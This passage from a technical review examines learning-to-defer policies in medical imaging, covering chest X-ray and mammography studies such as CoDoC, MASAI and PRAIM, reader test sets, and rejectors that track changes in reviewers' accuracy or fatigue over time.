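| 0.02 | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.760 |
| 0.05 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.745 |
| 0.10 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |

The crude rule has an unfair advantage because it was based on the test scores. Still, it achieves half of the gain when deferring to a radiologist carries no penalty, and more than half when it does. At a penalty of 0.05, it does slightly better than the trained system. With only 65 test X-rays, differences of this size are uncertain.

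With real radiologists, routing that ignores who is reading gained 0.01 to 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The theory of Gao, Pang and colleagues would also let the system choose among named experts, but the X-ray experiment treats the 159 radiologists as interchangeable.

### One emergency physician and one machine

A study from Türkiye examines a single reader in much more detail. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician of ten years' experience on the X-rays of 920 patients. Each patient also had a CT scan within four hours, and both readers were judged against the CT reports on eight findings. CT reports are a more reliable reference than other readers' opinions of the same X-ray, but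 some of what a CT shows is invisible on an X-ray, so neither the physician nor the AI could have found everything.

The AI system and the physician made different mistakes. The AI system alone caught 48% of the pneumothoraces, and the physician alone caught 8%. The physician alone caught 25% of the atelectasis cases. The AI system caught 73% of all findings and the physician caught 62%, and at least one of them caught 90%.

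Knowing that this physician and the AI system make different errors is not enough to write a deferral policy fitted to the physician. The AI system was more accurate on all eight findings, by 4 to 8 percentage points, so a policy based only on which finding is in question would never defer to the physician. Counting missed findings more heavily than false alarms doesn't change this. The physician missed fewer cases only for lung opacity (59, against the AI system's 60), and raised 66 more false alarms there. To use what the physician sees and the AI system doesn't, a rejector would have to recognise individual X-rays on which the AI system is likely to fail and the physician isn't.

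Damar and Yaman also simulated two ways of combining the separate readings. If a finding counts as present when either reader reports it, the pair catches 90% of findings but wrongly reports 10% of absent ones, compared with 3% for the AI system alone. This adds about 210 true findings and 430 false alarms, and lowers overall accuracy from 93% to 90%. If a missed finding is twice as bad as a false alarm, as the radiologists in the American and Vietnamese experiment seemed to think, the added true findings roughly offset the added false alarms. Requiring both readers to agree almost eliminates false alarms but catches only 45% of findings.

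Both combinations need the physician to read every X-ray, so they save no work. Nobody observed how the physician would have reacted to seeing the AI system's output. The physician also didn't have the patients' histories, which had helped the radiologists in the larger experiment. A study with one reader can't show whether a colleague would have made the same mistakes. If so, a policy for the average physician would work just as well.

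### Testing a personal policy on held-out cases

A direct test of tailoring would divide each radiologist's unaided readings into two halves. It would fit one policy to her own first half and another to everybody's first halves, then run both on her second half with the same limit on deferrals. None of the results above includes this comparison. Yu and colleagues used separate cases to measure skill and benefit, but they tried to predict the effect of advice. The assignment policies average over radiologists, and the study of one physician includes no other physicians for comparison.

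Collab-CXR would allow at least a small version of the test. Its 33 Vietnamese radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays without AI, once with the clinical history and once without. By the earlier rule for counting labels, half of those patients (30) would be enough to distinguish a radiologist who is right 80% of the time from the machine only if their accuracies differ by about 15 percentage points. Dividing the 30 among several kinds of case would make only very large differences detectable. The average gain over all 33 radiologists would be easier to measure than the gain for any one of them.

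So far, the chest X-ray data support tailoring by overall skill more than tailoring by kind of case. Radiologists differ in skill, the differences persist, and some radiologists are better than the AI system while others are worse. No one yet knows whether their strengths vary enough from finding to finding to justify personal profiles.

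## Deferral in breast screening and other clinics

In breast screening in the UK and much of Europe, two people, called readers, look at every mammogram, and a third reader or a group of colleagues settles disagreements. They find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. An AI system that could safely clear even half of the mammograms would save readers a lot of work.

Several AI systems now share this work with human readers, in simulations or in real screening programmes. Their makers may adjust them to a hospital's patients and equipment, but none of those described below tailors its deferral policy to an individual reader.

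### How CoDoC learns when to defer

Researchers at Google and DeepMind built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to work with diagnostic software that a hospital already owns. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which became a *Nature Medicine* paper in July 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged because regulators often require the software to stay as it was when they approved it. For each image, CoDoC receives only the AI's confidence score, and it learns at which scores to defer to a clinician.

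CoDoC learns from past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. These cases fall into four groups: cancers that clinicians caught, cancers they missed, healthy women they cleared, and healthy women they recalled for more tests. CoDoC estimates how common each AI score is in each group.

Write z for the score and θ for the threshold at which the machine reports cancer. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much finding cancers counts compared with clearing healthy women. Below θ, the machine would clear the woman. Deferring there gains the cancers that clinicians would catch, at the price of some false alarms:

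advantage(z) = λ · P(z and caught | cancer) − (1 − λ) · P(z and recalled | healthy)

At θ or above, the machine would recall her. Deferring there spares some healthy women a recall and loses some cancers:

advantage(z) = (1 − λ) · P(z and cleared | healthy) − λ · P(z and missed | cancer)

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. For example, with λ = 0.5, an invented band of scores just below θ might contain 10% of all cancers and 2% of all healthy women. If clinicians catch 60% of those cancers and recall 10% of those healthy women, the advantage is 0.5 × 0.06 − 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.029, so CoDoC defers. Another band, with very low scores, might contain 0.5% of the cancers and 40% of the healthy women. If clinicians catch half of those cancers and recall 3% of those healthy women, the advantage is about −0.005, so the machine clears everyone in the band.

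When the past cases include few cancers, many cutoffs fit them equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before it compares them. Smoothing made almost no difference with large training sets, but it improved results on new cases when the training set was small.

CoDoC's training data include the clinician's opinion but not the clinician's name, so CoDoC is a population policy. A hospital could in principle train it on one reader's cases, but the UK version was fitted to 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers. Someone who reads the NHS minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year would need more than two years to read that many. One US version was fitted to data with only 26 cancers, but a policy fitted to so few is much less certain.

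### Results in mammography and tuberculosis screening

In the table below, the first number in each pair is sensitivity, the percentage of people with the disease whom the clinicians or the system flagged. The second is specificity, the percentage of people without the disease whom they cleared. Some cells have two pairs because Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC once for sensitivity and once for specificity.

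| Setting | Clinicians | Machine alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 or 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 or 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, site new to the AI | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 or 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, another maker's AI | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
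| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity looks low because it counts cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. With deferral to double reading, human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth. Even a fifth is a large reduction relative to two readers and an arbitrator.

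The fourth row is much weaker evidence because its test set contained only about 30 cancers. The difference between the machine's 86.7% and the radiologists' 96.7% is three cancers.

The tuberculosis data came from three screening centres in Dhaka, where 23,954 people had both a chest X-ray and a sputum test. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had read the X-rays. CoDoC improved on three of the systems, using a human read for roughly one in every three or four patients. With the two strongest systems, it gained specificity but lost some sensitivity, and was no better overall than the AI alone.

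Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any rule of this kind could have helped those two systems. They allowed CoDoC up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral and trained it on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even so, it barely improved on the machine. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. But the limit applies only to rules that use the score alone. A rule that also used information about the image or the reader might still identify cases worth deferring.

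### Unfamiliar sites and unfamiliar readers

At the US site in the third row, the diagnostic AI had not been trained on data from the local population, and it did worse there than in the UK. CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the radiologists, and reduced human reads by 55%. But the researchers had first refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. The result therefore supports fitting a policy to each site, but doesn't show that a rule fitted in the UK would work in the US.

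Dvijotham and colleagues also used the UK data to test CoDoC on readers whose decisions were not used in training. It improved every reader's sensitivity or specificity, by an average of 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points respectively. They conclude that CoDoC did not need to be personalised for each reader. This is reassuring for a hospital with changing staff, but the test compared CoDoC with each reader working alone, not with a policy tailored to that reader, which might have done better still.

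A similar limitation appears with patients. In women over 70, the machine raised many more false alarms than the readers did. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases without knowing their age, because their scores fell more often in the bands where it defers. This recovered much of the specificity the machine had lost, but not enough to match the readers. A score can only partly make up for facts the rule doesn't receive, such as the patient's age or the reader's identity.

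All of these results come from simulations on past records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The idea has nevertheless spread to other clinics. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies it to staging liver fibrosis (scarring) on CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the machine was better at early fibrosis. The combined system reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 74% to 92%. This policy also divides the work between a machine and radiologists in general, rather than one particular radiologist.

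### MASAI and PRAIM

Two very large studies have used machine scores in live screening programmes. In both, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the machine's coverage was zero. The score influenced how much human attention each mammogram received.

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. Half had standard double reading, and for the other half an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scores of 10 went to two. The system also highlighted suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the highlighting.

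The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* gives the earlier findings of 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, with no increase in false positives. Cutting two reads per woman by 44% leaves about 1.1, so nearly all of the mammograms had a single reader.

The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The paper looked at interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is the 12% reduction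 in AusDoc's headline, but it amounts to about 82 cancers against 93, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement is no worse, and it did. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged any of the most suspicious 1.5% to be unsuspicious, the software's "safety net" displayed a warning and prompted a second look.

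Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were about the same. The safety net led directly to 204 cancer diagnoses. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that would never have harmed some women. The paper could not yet report interval cancers.

The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, which nearly invalidated the study. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in the new viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. Although the software treated all readers the same, Eisemann and colleagues had to reweight the data so that the mammograms read with and without it had a similar mix of machine predictions and readers.

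They also calculated the results of real deferral, in which nobody would have read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In the group with AI, radiologists had found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, and these cancers would have gone undetected.

### Why double reading leaves little room for names

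In a double-reading programme, a mammogram's outcome depends on a pair of readers, and the pairs keep changing. PRAIM had 119 radiologists at 12 sites, or about ten per site. Ten people can form 45 pairs, so 12 sites of that size would have 540 possible pairs. Eisemann and colleagues counted 547 different sets of readers, a few of which may have included a supervising third radiologist. Within each site, almost everyone seems to have read with almost everyone else.

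Each set of readers examined 844 women on average, with about five detected cancers among them, which is too few to fit a deferral policy. A programme could instead describe each radiologist separately and combine the two descriptions, but it would need to know how often the two make the same mistakes. The possible gain is also smaller than with a single reader, because the average skill of randomly paired readers varies only about 70% as much as individual skill. The consensus meeting probably reduces the differences further.

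Timing is also an obstacle, because the service may not know who will read a mammogram when the AI is ready to route it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently alongside normal work at 12 NHS screening sites in London. The AI typically finished 17.7 minutes after the scan, and the first human read came about two days later. Software could store the AI's score and decide whether to defer once a reader logs in, but the service would then not know in advance how many reads it had to staff.

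A rule based only on the machine's score avoids all this. It works the same way for a locum on her first day as for the head of the department, and a manager can use past scores to predict how much reading it will leave for clinicians.

### The test sets that UK readers already take

The UK regularly tests every breast screening reader on cases with known answers, which most health systems don't do. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, state that all UK breast screening readers must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Each set has 60 difficult cases. A reader's completed set is close to what an adaptive policy needs as a context set, and the hospital has already paid for it.

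The sets are rich in cancers. The eight sets from 2015 to 2022 contained between 16 and 41 breasts with cancer, with an average of 30 (Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues, 2023, *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*). In the five NHS services that Kelly and colleagues studied, screening found 8 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a reader would need about nine months at the NHS minimum to see 30 cancers.

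Mistakes also take longer to show up in ordinary records than on a test set, where a miss can be seen the same day. Of the 2,001 cancers in the same five services, 1,125 were found only after the screening visit, either as interval cancers or at the next round three years later. Some of these would have been invisible on the earlier mammogram, but others were misses.

A reader's score on even one test set is moderately informative about their overall detection rate. In the 2017 set, readers detected 86.3% of the cancers on average, with a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points. With 34 breasts containing cancer, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.9 points. By the method used earlier for the chest X-rays, real differences between readers account for about two thirds of the variance. Across the eight sets, this share ranges from 41% to 70%.

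But part of that real difference is in caution rather than skill. The published standard deviations for 2017 imply a correlation of about −0.36 between finding cancers and correctly clearing healthy breasts, so readers who found more cancers also tended to recall more healthy women. Whether such a reader is better than the machine depends on how heavily the programme weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm.

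Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared 1,258 of these readers with a commercial AI system on ten PERFORMS sets. Lunit, which makes the system, funded the work. The average reader detected 87.5% of the breasts with cancer and the AI system detected 88.7%. The system correctly cleared 87.4% of the breasts without cancer, compared with 79.2% for the readers. Because the detection rates are so close, many readers must have a higher rate than the system and many a lower one, so tailoring the deferral policy to each reader could help.

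Readers in the study had completed 5.6 sets on average, containing about 177 cancerous breasts. By the earlier rule for counting labels, that is enough to detect a 6-point difference between a machine's detection rate and that of a reader who finds 80% of cancers. But a rejector has to choose which cases to defer before anyone knows which are cancers. It must therefore use visible features such as calcifications (specks of calcium), and 5.6 sets contain only about 32 cancers with calcifications. With that few, the reader and the machine would have to differ by 14 points for the difference to be detectable. PERFORMS could support tailoring by overall skill now, but tailoring by type of lesion only for readers whose skill varies greatly between types.

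Test behaviour also differs from everyday behaviour. Across 452 readers in England, results on the PERFORMS test correlated only weakly with everyday reading (0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for recall rates), although Chen and colleagues say the test reflects everyday reading accurately. Chance variation in both measurements explains part of the weak correlation. Readers also know that a wrong answer on a test will not harm a patient.

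The 2020 set, which readers took during the pandemic lockdown, shows the risk of relying on one year's results. Detection rose to 94.9%, but readers correctly cleared only 78.9% of healthy breasts. Michalopoulou and colleagues attribute this at least partly to readers having had less live screening to do, although the cases may also have differed in difficulty. The pattern was gone by 2021, so a policy fitted to the 2020 results would no longer have matched how these people read.

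Few other countries could copy the approach quickly. Michalopoulou, Gilbert and Chen cite a 2023 survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging that found large differences in how European countries check the quality of reading. A programme without a test like PERFORMS would have to collect its labels from scratch.

### How often readers come and go

The available figures on turnover among readers are old and indirect. Rogers, Bradley and colleagues (2012), in *Film-reading workload in the West Midlands*, counted 71 people who read screening mammograms in that English region between April 2008 and March 2011. Only 47 read for all three years, so the other 24, about a third, must have joined, left or worked there only for a time.

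The number of cases per reader ranged from 35 to 49,053. The person who read 35 mammograms probably saw no cancer, and a 60-case test would have taken that person longer than reading those mammograms.

As a rough check, Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reports 59 new participants and 726 experienced ones on one PERFORMS set, so about 7.5% of the readers were new. If the 24 people in the West Midlands came and went evenly over three years, that would be about 11% of the staff per year. It seems fair to guess that around one in ten UK screening readers arrived or left each year at that time. Neither figure includes radiologists who cover for a colleague for a week.

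Chen's newcomers detected 72% of the cancers, against 86% for the experienced readers. Given this gap, a service could compromise between a tailored policy and a population policy by keeping one policy for new readers and another for everyone else, and moving new readers to the second policy after a year or two. This would need no labels from any individual. It would fail for an unusually good newcomer, but so would a population policy.

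### Changing a policy inside a medical device

Even fitting an AI system to a site has proved difficult. Kelly and colleagues set a recall threshold for each of two London services, using mammograms from about 2016, and switched the system on in late 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively. One cause was newer X-ray equipment, and another was that the readers had become more specific over the years.

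After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. One service met this target, with 6.7% against 4.7%, but the other ended at 10% against 4.7%. The researchers had to rely on recall rates because nobody knew yet which women had cancer.

The same would be true of a policy for one reader. A service can estimate her recall rate to within about two percentage points from 500 mammograms, or about five weeks of work, but estimating her rate of missed cancers takes years. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in a subgroup of women requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. For a subgroup made up of one reader's patients, that would be two to three years of reading at the NHS minimum volume.

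Professional guidance favors more checking. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). It recommends that hospitals test an AI model on their own target population before using it and then monitor it for changes in accuracy. The societies see a greater need for monitoring when a system acts autonomously or continues to learn, and a tailored deferral policy may do both.

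The maker of a medical device also can't change it at will. In the United States, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance allows for both changes to every copy of the device and local changes that differ between hospitals.

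A maker could try to use such a plan to cover refitting the deferral threshold for each new reader. The plan would have to specify in advance how much evidence a new threshold requires. If it required the precision that Kelly and colleagues recommend for subgroups, each reader would first have to complete five to seven PERFORMS sets. The software may also change in the meantime. During PRAIM's 20 months, the maker updated the underlying AI models three times, and each update could have changed which readers were better than the machine.

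## Reviewers whose accuracy changes during the working week

A hospital's deferral policy can become mismatched to its reviewers even if the staff and software stay the same, because people's accuracy varies over the day. The gain formula for tailoring still applies if we treat each part of the day as a separate reviewer. If a radiologist is right on 95% of cases in the morning and 75% in the afternoon, the numbers are the same as in the earlier worked example. With a machine that is right on 86%, a policy that takes the hour into account scores 0.905, and one fitted to her daily average scores 0.86.

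As with differences among reviewers, a change in one reviewer's accuracy matters only if it moves from above the machine's accuracy to below it, or the reverse. For example, a machine that is less than 90% accurate should defer all day to a radiologist whose accuracy falls from 99% to 90%.

### How much readers change in a day

Mou and colleagues cite a mammography result to motivate their work on drift. *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) found that radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of normal mammograms between 8 and 10 a.m., but only 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon. The figure was 81.39% in mid-afternoon and 73.95% between 4 and 6 p.m. The test included 40 normal cases, so the difference between early and late morning amounts to four or five extra false alarms. Cancer detection did not change significantly.

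This is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The radiologists read 60 cases in two-hour sessions at annual conferences, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020). The conference version of the study, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), reports 197 assessments, the same as the number of radiologists, so each probably took the test once. The study therefore probably compares people who came early with people who came later, rather than the same people over time. The researchers ruled out fatigue, since nobody had worked a full day, and suggested that radiologists are more cautious at some hours than at others.

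Two much larger studies used records of routine screening. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Of the cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, a radiologist flagged 88.6% at the 10th mammogram in a sitting and 85.9% at the 150th. The share of healthy women whom the radiologist cleared rose from 94.8% to 95.9%.

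Whether the reviewer got worse depends on how a hospital weighs missed cancers against false alarms. Per 10,000 women, she would flag about one fewer cancer and raise about 110 fewer false alarms. A deferral policy that counts all errors equally would treat this as an improvement. It would be a decline only if a missed cancer were at least 90 times as bad as a false alarm.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 readers and 1.07 million women in England for *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024). They found no fall in cancer detection as readers went through up to 200 mammograms without a break. Readers correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the working day and 96.5% after the 90th. A break of 20 minutes or more partly undid the improvement. In part of the data, two readers went through each batch in opposite orders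 and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the drop in recalls wasn't simply because the later women were healthier.

A deferral system designed on the assumption that readers tire would have taken cases away from these readers as they were getting better at clearing healthy women. Tracking the changes in their accuracy would also gain very little. If a reader spends half her time at 95.3% and half at 96.5%, the maximum gain under the formula is 0.3 percentage points on healthy women, reached only if the machine's accuracy is midway between the two. For the four figures from the conference workshop, the maximum is 2.3 points. But these figures are averages, and some individuals' accuracy may change much more.

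Very long shifts seem to be more harmful. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours in a row. Their preliminary reports had major discrepancies with the final reports in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In an analysis of 2.9 million examinations from many specialties, major discrepancies were also more common with longer shifts and heavier workloads.

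The deferral policy can change how people read mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain their results with the theory that when cancers are rare, readers search each image more briefly and are less willing to call something a cancer. If a machine keeps the clearly normal mammograms, a larger share of those left for the reader will show cancer. Her habits may then change, and the readings that the hospital used to fit the policy would no longer reflect how she reads.

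### A rejector with a memory

Mou and colleagues built two kinds of time-aware policy. The simpler one has a separate "defer" output for each position in a session, so it can defer to the reviewer more readily at some positions than at others. A session of 50 images needs 50 of these outputs.

The history-based rejector uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the session from one case to the next:

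1. The network extracts features from the new image.
2. It combines them with its summary of the session so far and with a number that records whether the reviewer's last checked decision was right (1) or wrong (0).
3. From the updated summary it computes a deferral score, which the system compares with the classifier's scores as usual.
4. If the system defers and somebody checks the reviewer's answer, the result becomes the number for the next case. If the machine decides, the old number stays.

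Writing H for the history of the session so far, the ideal system defers when

P(reviewer is right | x, H) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | x)

The old number has to stay because a reviewer who doesn't receive a case gives no answer to check. The simulated reviewers used in training answer every case, so the network learns from a complete record but later has to work with one full of gaps.

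### Photographs, X-rays and tweets

The first experiment used the CIFAR-10 photographs and accuracy curves from three real annotators. Of the 2,571 people who labelled these photographs in sessions of 200, only 18 were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. Nine of those 18 had failed the attention checks.

Mou and colleagues picked three of the 18 annotators. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Annotator 1004's accuracy dropped to about 15% around the hundredth image and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers smoothed each record into a 50-step curve and trained deferral policies on simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed it. The baseline was a policy fitted to the same annotator without information about time.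 The table shows team accuracy in per cent.

| Annotator | Policy that ignores time | One output per step | History-based policy | Gain of history-based policy on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | +3.8 |
| 1004 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | +1.8 |
| 54 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | +0.8 |

The history-based policy scored 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than the baseline in the simulation. For the last column, Mou and colleagues replayed the 200 answers each annotator had actually given. The gains were similar, though the smallest could be due to chance.

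The replay is not fully independent, because the accuracy curves came from the same 200 answers. In effect, the policy had already learned when each person's accuracy dropped. Annotator 1004's accuracy collapsed around the hundredth image in one session, and we don't know whether it would collapse at the same point in another. The replay does show that the gain persists when a reviewer finds some images harder than others, which the simulation did not include.

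The second experiment used CheXpert chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week. The score was AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a patient with a finding above one without it, averaged over 14 findings. Both time-aware policies raised it from 0.792 to about 0.837. When the radiologist's accuracy followed a pattern taken from emergency radiology, they raised it from 0.774 to about 0.807. The baseline had a separate model for each weekday, so these gains came from tracking changes in accuracy within a day.

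The drift in this experiment was far larger than any drift Mou and colleagues had found in real radiologists. They took the weekly pattern from an analysis of 117,402 preliminary reports by trainees, which measured how closely each report resembled the version senior staff had reviewed. They doubled the fluctuations and rescaled them to the range of three radiologists' accuracies, 69.5% to 88.5%. Even then, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week.

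Mou and colleagues therefore amplified the variation again, by a factor of two between days and six within each day (three for the emergency pattern). The resulting radiologist's accuracy can range from perfect to no better than a coin toss. The paper calls this a stress test, and it shows that the method can follow a reviewer who changes drastically. But a hospital should pay more attention to the version before this amplification, in which a tailored policy that ignored the time would have done about as well.

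The third experiment used three invented accuracy curves for a moderator who labels tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Each curve covered only ten tweets.

| Moderator's accuracy over ten tweets | Policy that ignores time | One model per step | History-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 100% to 55% | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Rises from 85% to 99%, then falls towards 60% | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
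| Rises from 65% towards 100% | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.9 |

The classifier alone was right about 88% of the time, and every curve crossed that level. These conditions favour a time-aware policy, yet it gained only 0.9 to 1.4 points. Real moderators' accuracy changes more slowly, and how moderation teams are organised also matters.

### What the record of right and wrong answers adds

A policy can use the time without using any information about the reviewer's recent decisions. To measure how much those decisions contribute, Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback from the history-based policy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. This lowered the result by 0.36 points for Annotator 454 and by at most 0.05 for the other two. Almost all of the gain came from the time pattern that the network had learned in training.

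For Annotator 454, feedback added 0.15 points instead of 0.36 when it arrived only every ten images. Reversing 30% of the outcomes at random reduced the gain less, to 0.27 points. Delayed feedback is worse than noisy feedback when a reviewer's accuracy is changing, which is a problem for clinics that wait weeks for a biopsy result.

Feedback should matter more when a reviewer departs from the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues tested this by lowering the reviewer's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points for five images. Feedback then improved performance by up to 0.58 points, but it didn't make up for the unexpected drop. For Annotator 1004, the history-based policy's lead over the policy that ignored time shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74 during the largest drop.

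By the earlier rule for counting labels, it takes about 28 checked decisions to tell a reviewer with 80% accuracy from one with 95%. A dip in accuracy that lasts five images is over long before then, so no rejector can react to it reliably.

The memory also hurt performance in one test, in which sessions ran ten images longer than in training. When Annotator 54's accuracy on the extra images was ten points lower than at the end of the training curve, the history-based policy did 1.6 points worse than the policy that ignored time. The simpler policy, which just reused its last output, did better than the baseline in every version of this test.

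### When each deferral tires the reviewer

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy depends on how many cases the machine has deferred to her so far. Her accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Cases that the machine decides don't tire her. A timetable, by contrast, doesn't account for how many cases the machine has sent her since lunch when predicting her accuracy at 4 p.m.

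When each deferral uses up some of a reviewer's attention, comparing her accuracy with the machine's case by case is no longer the best rule. In a hypothetical session of 200 cases, the machine is right on 85% of the first 150 and 60% of the last 50. The reviewer is right on 95% of the first 50 cases she receives and 70% after that. A system that looks only at the current case defers the first 50 and the last 50, gaining 10 percentage points on each case, or 10 more correct decisions than the machine alone. A system that defers only the last 50 gains 35 points on each, or 17.5 more correct decisions, and the reviewer handles half as many cases.

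Zhang and colleagues train their system by trial and error on simulated sessions. It receives a point for every correct decision and a penalty if the number of cases it defers falls outside a set range. The penalty grows during training. The next table shows accuracy in per cent on photographs with 100 classes, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Simulated reviewer | Best ordinary method, fitted to this pattern | Fatigue-aware, fitted to this pattern | Fatigue-aware, trained on many patterns |
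|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 78.8 | 79.6 | 79.7 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Tires fast | 67.4 | 72.4 | 71.7 |

The fatigue-aware system gained about four or five points with reviewers who tired and less than one with a reviewer who hardly tired. Adding a memory to an ordinary system, without the planning, improved results when the machine kept most cases and worsened them when the reviewer received most cases.

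The last two columns matter more for choosing between tailored and population policies. A policy trained on many different fatigue curves came within 0.7 points of one trained on exactly the right curve. At least in this simulation, a hospital would gain little by fitting the policy to how one reviewer tires. It would only need to count the cases she has handled since she started.

The fatigue curves are the weak part of the evidence. The simulated reviewer who tires fast falls from above 90% accuracy to below 50% within 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues' system also beat the others with a curve from a 1997 mammography study, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the English readers showed no loss of cancer detection over 200 readings. Those readers did change with the number of mammograms since their last break, so counting cases partly fits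 the English data, but the simulation has no breaks and resets the reviewer only between sessions.

### Learning only from whoever decided

All these policies learn the pattern of drift before deployment. An online system learns it during deployment, from whatever feedback it receives. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the standard terms for the types of feedback. Full-information feedback shows the system how every available choice would have turned out, while bandit feedback shows only the outcome of the choice it made.

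*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* assumes bandit feedback. If the machine answers, the algorithm learns whether that answer was right, but not what the right answer was or whether a reviewer would have found it. If a reviewer answers, it learns whether the reviewer was right and what the consultation cost.

Like the personalised assistance that Bhatt and colleagues tested, the algorithm sometimes has to explore by picking at random among all possible answers and all available reviewers. It does this on a set share of cases and gives the results extra weight to make up for their rarity. In the version with the proven guarantee, the share is at most half and falls to 10% by the thousandth case.

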